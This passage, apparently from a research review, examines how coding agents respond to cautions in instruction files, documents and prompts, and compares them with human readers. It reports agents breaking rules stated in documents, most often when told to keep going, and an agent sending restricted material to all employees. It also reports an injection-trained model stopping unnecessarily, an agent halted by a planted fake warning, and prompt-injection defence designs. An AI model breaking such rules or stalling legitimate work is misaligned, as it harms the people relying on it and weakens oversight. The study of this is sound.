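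Agents use specific instructions in instruction files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents ran the Python tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. However, the files didn't significantly raise the share of tasks that agents completed, and they increased costs by up to 23% on average. A command that runs tests inside a sandbox would be a good candidate for an instruction file because the agent can follow it directly.

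*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,541 commits that agents made in projects with instruction files. The agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but compliance was split between instructions they followed consistently and others they never followed. An average can hide this split, because a rate of 70% might mean that an agent follows every rule most of the time, or that it always follows seven of ten rules and never the other three. A team would have to check its safety rules one by one to find out which.

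The method can check only instructions that leave evidence in the code. An agent that obeys a rule to ask before deleting files may produce the same commit as one that ignores it. Safety rules are also uncommon in instruction files. Voria and colleagues cite a survey of 2,303 such files, of which only 14.5% covered security.

### One reminder or a reminder at every record

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest test of centralized and contextual cautions for models, using a game about time travel. An agent can read some records, then travel back once to change the past. The rules state that whatever the agent has read will stay true. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was on a van. The agent can travel back and put it there, unless it has already seen a photo of the head left behind in the hall. Looking at the photo first lowers the best possible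 chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Zhang then added a sentence warning that reading a record can make some changes impossible. The warning appeared either once, after the rule, or as a note under every record. A third version specified which fact each record would fix in place.

| Model | Harmful records read with the rule alone | One reminder after the rule | Reminder under every record | Specific note under every record |
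|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | About half as many | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | About a third fewer | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | About half as many | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | No improvement | No improvement | 81% |

A fifth model, DeepSeek Flash, read harmful records in only 4% of games even without a reminder. The general reminder worked about as well as the specific note for the three newer models in the table, so they could work out the danger themselves when prompted at each record. The reminder also appeared under harmless records, but these models still read the useful ones in at least 95% of games. Google's developers stopped trusting FindBugs after too many unhelpful comments, but two or three unnecessary notes in a short game had no such effect.

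The reminder under every record was both closer to the decision and more frequent, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Repeating the sentence three times after the rule would help separate them. Zhang suggests that cautions may work better in each tool's description than in the agent's general instructions, but didn't test this. In another benchmark that Zhang cites, describing a function's effects in its documentation had no measurable benefit.

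Repeating a caution can reduce compliance. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) moved a formatting rule, with its wording unchanged, into the table row it concerned, and compliance rose from 23% to 42%. Compliance was lower when the rule appeared in both places than when it appeared only in the row. The whole effect came from one of the two models, since the other followed the rule only 3–6% of the time wherever it appeared. This is a reason to test duplicate cautions, but too little evidence for a general rule against them.

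### Do models habituate?

The students in the app-permission experiment rejected fewer dangerous apps after three weeks because their experience from the earlier days still affected them. An ordinary language model carries nothing over between sessions, because using the model doesn't change it and a new session starts without the previous conversation. A warning on Friday should therefore have the same effect as the same warning on Monday, apart from the randomness in the model's output.

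With saved memory, an agent's judgement about one warning can affect how it treats later ones. Suppose an agent writes "urllib3 warnings are harmless" in its notes file after dealing with `getheaders()`. The note enters the context of every later session, including one in which urllib3 issues a serious warning. The note would work more like a file-wide suppression than like human fatigue, and a developer could remove it by deleting the line. However, *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) reports that instructions in such files accumulate and that people rarely remove them.

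Repetition within one context often strengthens a model's response. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied repetition priming, in which earlier exposure to an item strengthens the later response to it. The effect was strong in all seven base models, which have had no training in following instructions, but weaker in models with that training, where it faded with distance. Kutomanov reviews a study of long conversations in which repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points.

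But repetition could also teach a model to ignore warnings. If a context contains twenty warnings and the agent carried on successfully after each, the most obvious continuation is to carry on after the twenty-first. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem in which small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. In its worst example, a model wrote the same call six times. Adding an instruction did not help across the whole set of tasks. These models were responding to errors rather than warnings, and larger models may behave differently.

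*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) measures how a model's output deteriorates during one long response, and calls the word "fatigue" an analogy. Neither this decline nor the falling compliance with `// @tracked` is habituation, because both can occur when a rule appears only once.

A model could also have learned during training to ignore warnings, just as it learns deprecated calls from old code. In published logs, programs often continue after a warning. A habit learned from such logs would already be present at the first warning in a session, so starting a new session wouldn't remove it.

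No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether coding agents respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Researchers could test this by showing agents the same warning 1, 5, 20 or 50 times during harmless steps, then once before a dangerous one. They would need a comparison group that received unrelated text of the same length to distinguish the effect of repetition from that of a longer context.

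### Cautions from untrusted text

A caution in a library's documentation comes from neither the agent's user nor its developer, which may affect how much weight a model gives it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Unfinished-Bench*, using workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as processing a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task mentioned or in the user's request.

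| Where the rule appeared | Violations | Violations when the agent had instructions to keep going until the task was done |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages for 12 open models, which varied widely. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. All 12 broke rules in documents more often than rules from the user.

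In 98.3% of the document violations under instructions to keep going, the rule had appeared before the agent first used one of its work tools, so a better search system wouldn't have prevented them. In a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87. The source may not explain the entire gap, though, because the user's request also identified the items that the rule covered, while agents with the document had to work this out from the tools. The rules were also a company's own, and a model might treat a library's advice differently.

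Developers can use the stronger source by putting a caution in the prompt. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit safety warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe actions for most models, though the effect varied by type of risk. The best place within the prompt depends on the model. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving 160 rules from the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

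To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to resist instructions in documents or tell them to treat tool outputs as untrusted. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes the second approach. These defences could also lead a model to ignore a genuine caution, because it too is an instruction in retrieved text.

*RAISED* (2026) describes a side effect of training against prompt injection. A user authorised an agent to change a password from start to finish, and a tool returned the verification code. The original model used the code, but a version trained against prompt injection stopped and asked the user for it. *RAISED* attributes this to training that penalises following malicious directions in tool outputs but gives much less practice in using legitimate guidance. A model trained with its own method completed the task, so the side effect isn't inevitable. Nobody appears to have measured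 whether training against prompt injection also makes models ignore genuine safety cautions.

Believing every caution would be risky too. The logs in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) show an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro that stopped work because of a fake warning in a document, but dismissed the same warning on another task. On a third task, the agent sent all employees a document containing a real legal restriction, which was written in plain factual language without the usual warning words. These cases don't show how often each mistake happens, but they suggest that the agent was responding partly to the tone of a warning.

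Following a false caution usually does less harm than following a false instruction to send data elsewhere. An agent could therefore treat a caution in retrieved text as a reason to check. In one of the logs, the software labelled the text's source, and the agent compared the warning with trusted records and continued. An SDK's official documentation could have a similar label, though a label helps only if an attacker can't forge it.

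A stricter defence removes the caution completely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a separate model without tools convert the documentation into a formal API description. The coding agent receives only that description. The safest version limits method names to, for example, 30 characters, which leaves an attacker little room for instructions. It also excludes explanations and examples, so it omits every caution in a comment, warning box or security guide.

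A warning can survive as part of a name. React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` has 23 characters, which is within the 30-character limit, but Anthropic's `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions` has 31 and would be too long if the limit also covered options. Safe defaults and required arguments also survive. The format could include a few fixed labels too, such as `deletes_files` or `uses_network`, which the agent's software could use to decide when to require approval. An attacker might choose a false label but couldn't write a new instruction in it.

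### Human and model readers compared

In this comparison, "measured" means researchers tested the behaviour directly, even if only in a small or artificial study, and "inferred" means the entry is extrapolated from related evidence.

| Situation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The caution is away from the code | Measured: developers looking for code take longer to find it | Inferred: a search may return the code without it |
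| The caution is beside the relevant item | Measured: developers find it sooner | Measured in a game: with a reminder at each record, three of five models made far fewer harmful choices, and a fourth made few even without one |
| The warning relies on colour or an icon | Measured: an icon in the editor attracted more attention than highlighting | Inferred: conversion to plain text removes both |
| The caution is in the middle of a long text | Inferred: people who stop early miss it | Inferred: the effect depends on the model and the surrounding text, as it does for mathematics problems |
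| There are hundreds of instructions | Inferred: people overlook or distrust many of them | Measured for required words: leading 2026 models can include all 500. Inferred for cautions: compliance is lower |
| The warning recurs over several days | Measured: people reject fewer dangerous requests | Inferred: no change unless the software saves a memory |
| The warning recurs within a session | Measured: people look at it less each time | Inferred: repetition may strengthen the response or establish a pattern of carrying on |
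| The caution comes from a document instead of the person assigning the work | Inferred: people give it less weight | Measured: 12 open models broke such rules more often |
| The reader has already seen the caution | Measured: Google's engineers left most of the FindBugs warnings they reviewed unfixed | Measured: nearly all violations of rules in documents came after the rule had appeared |
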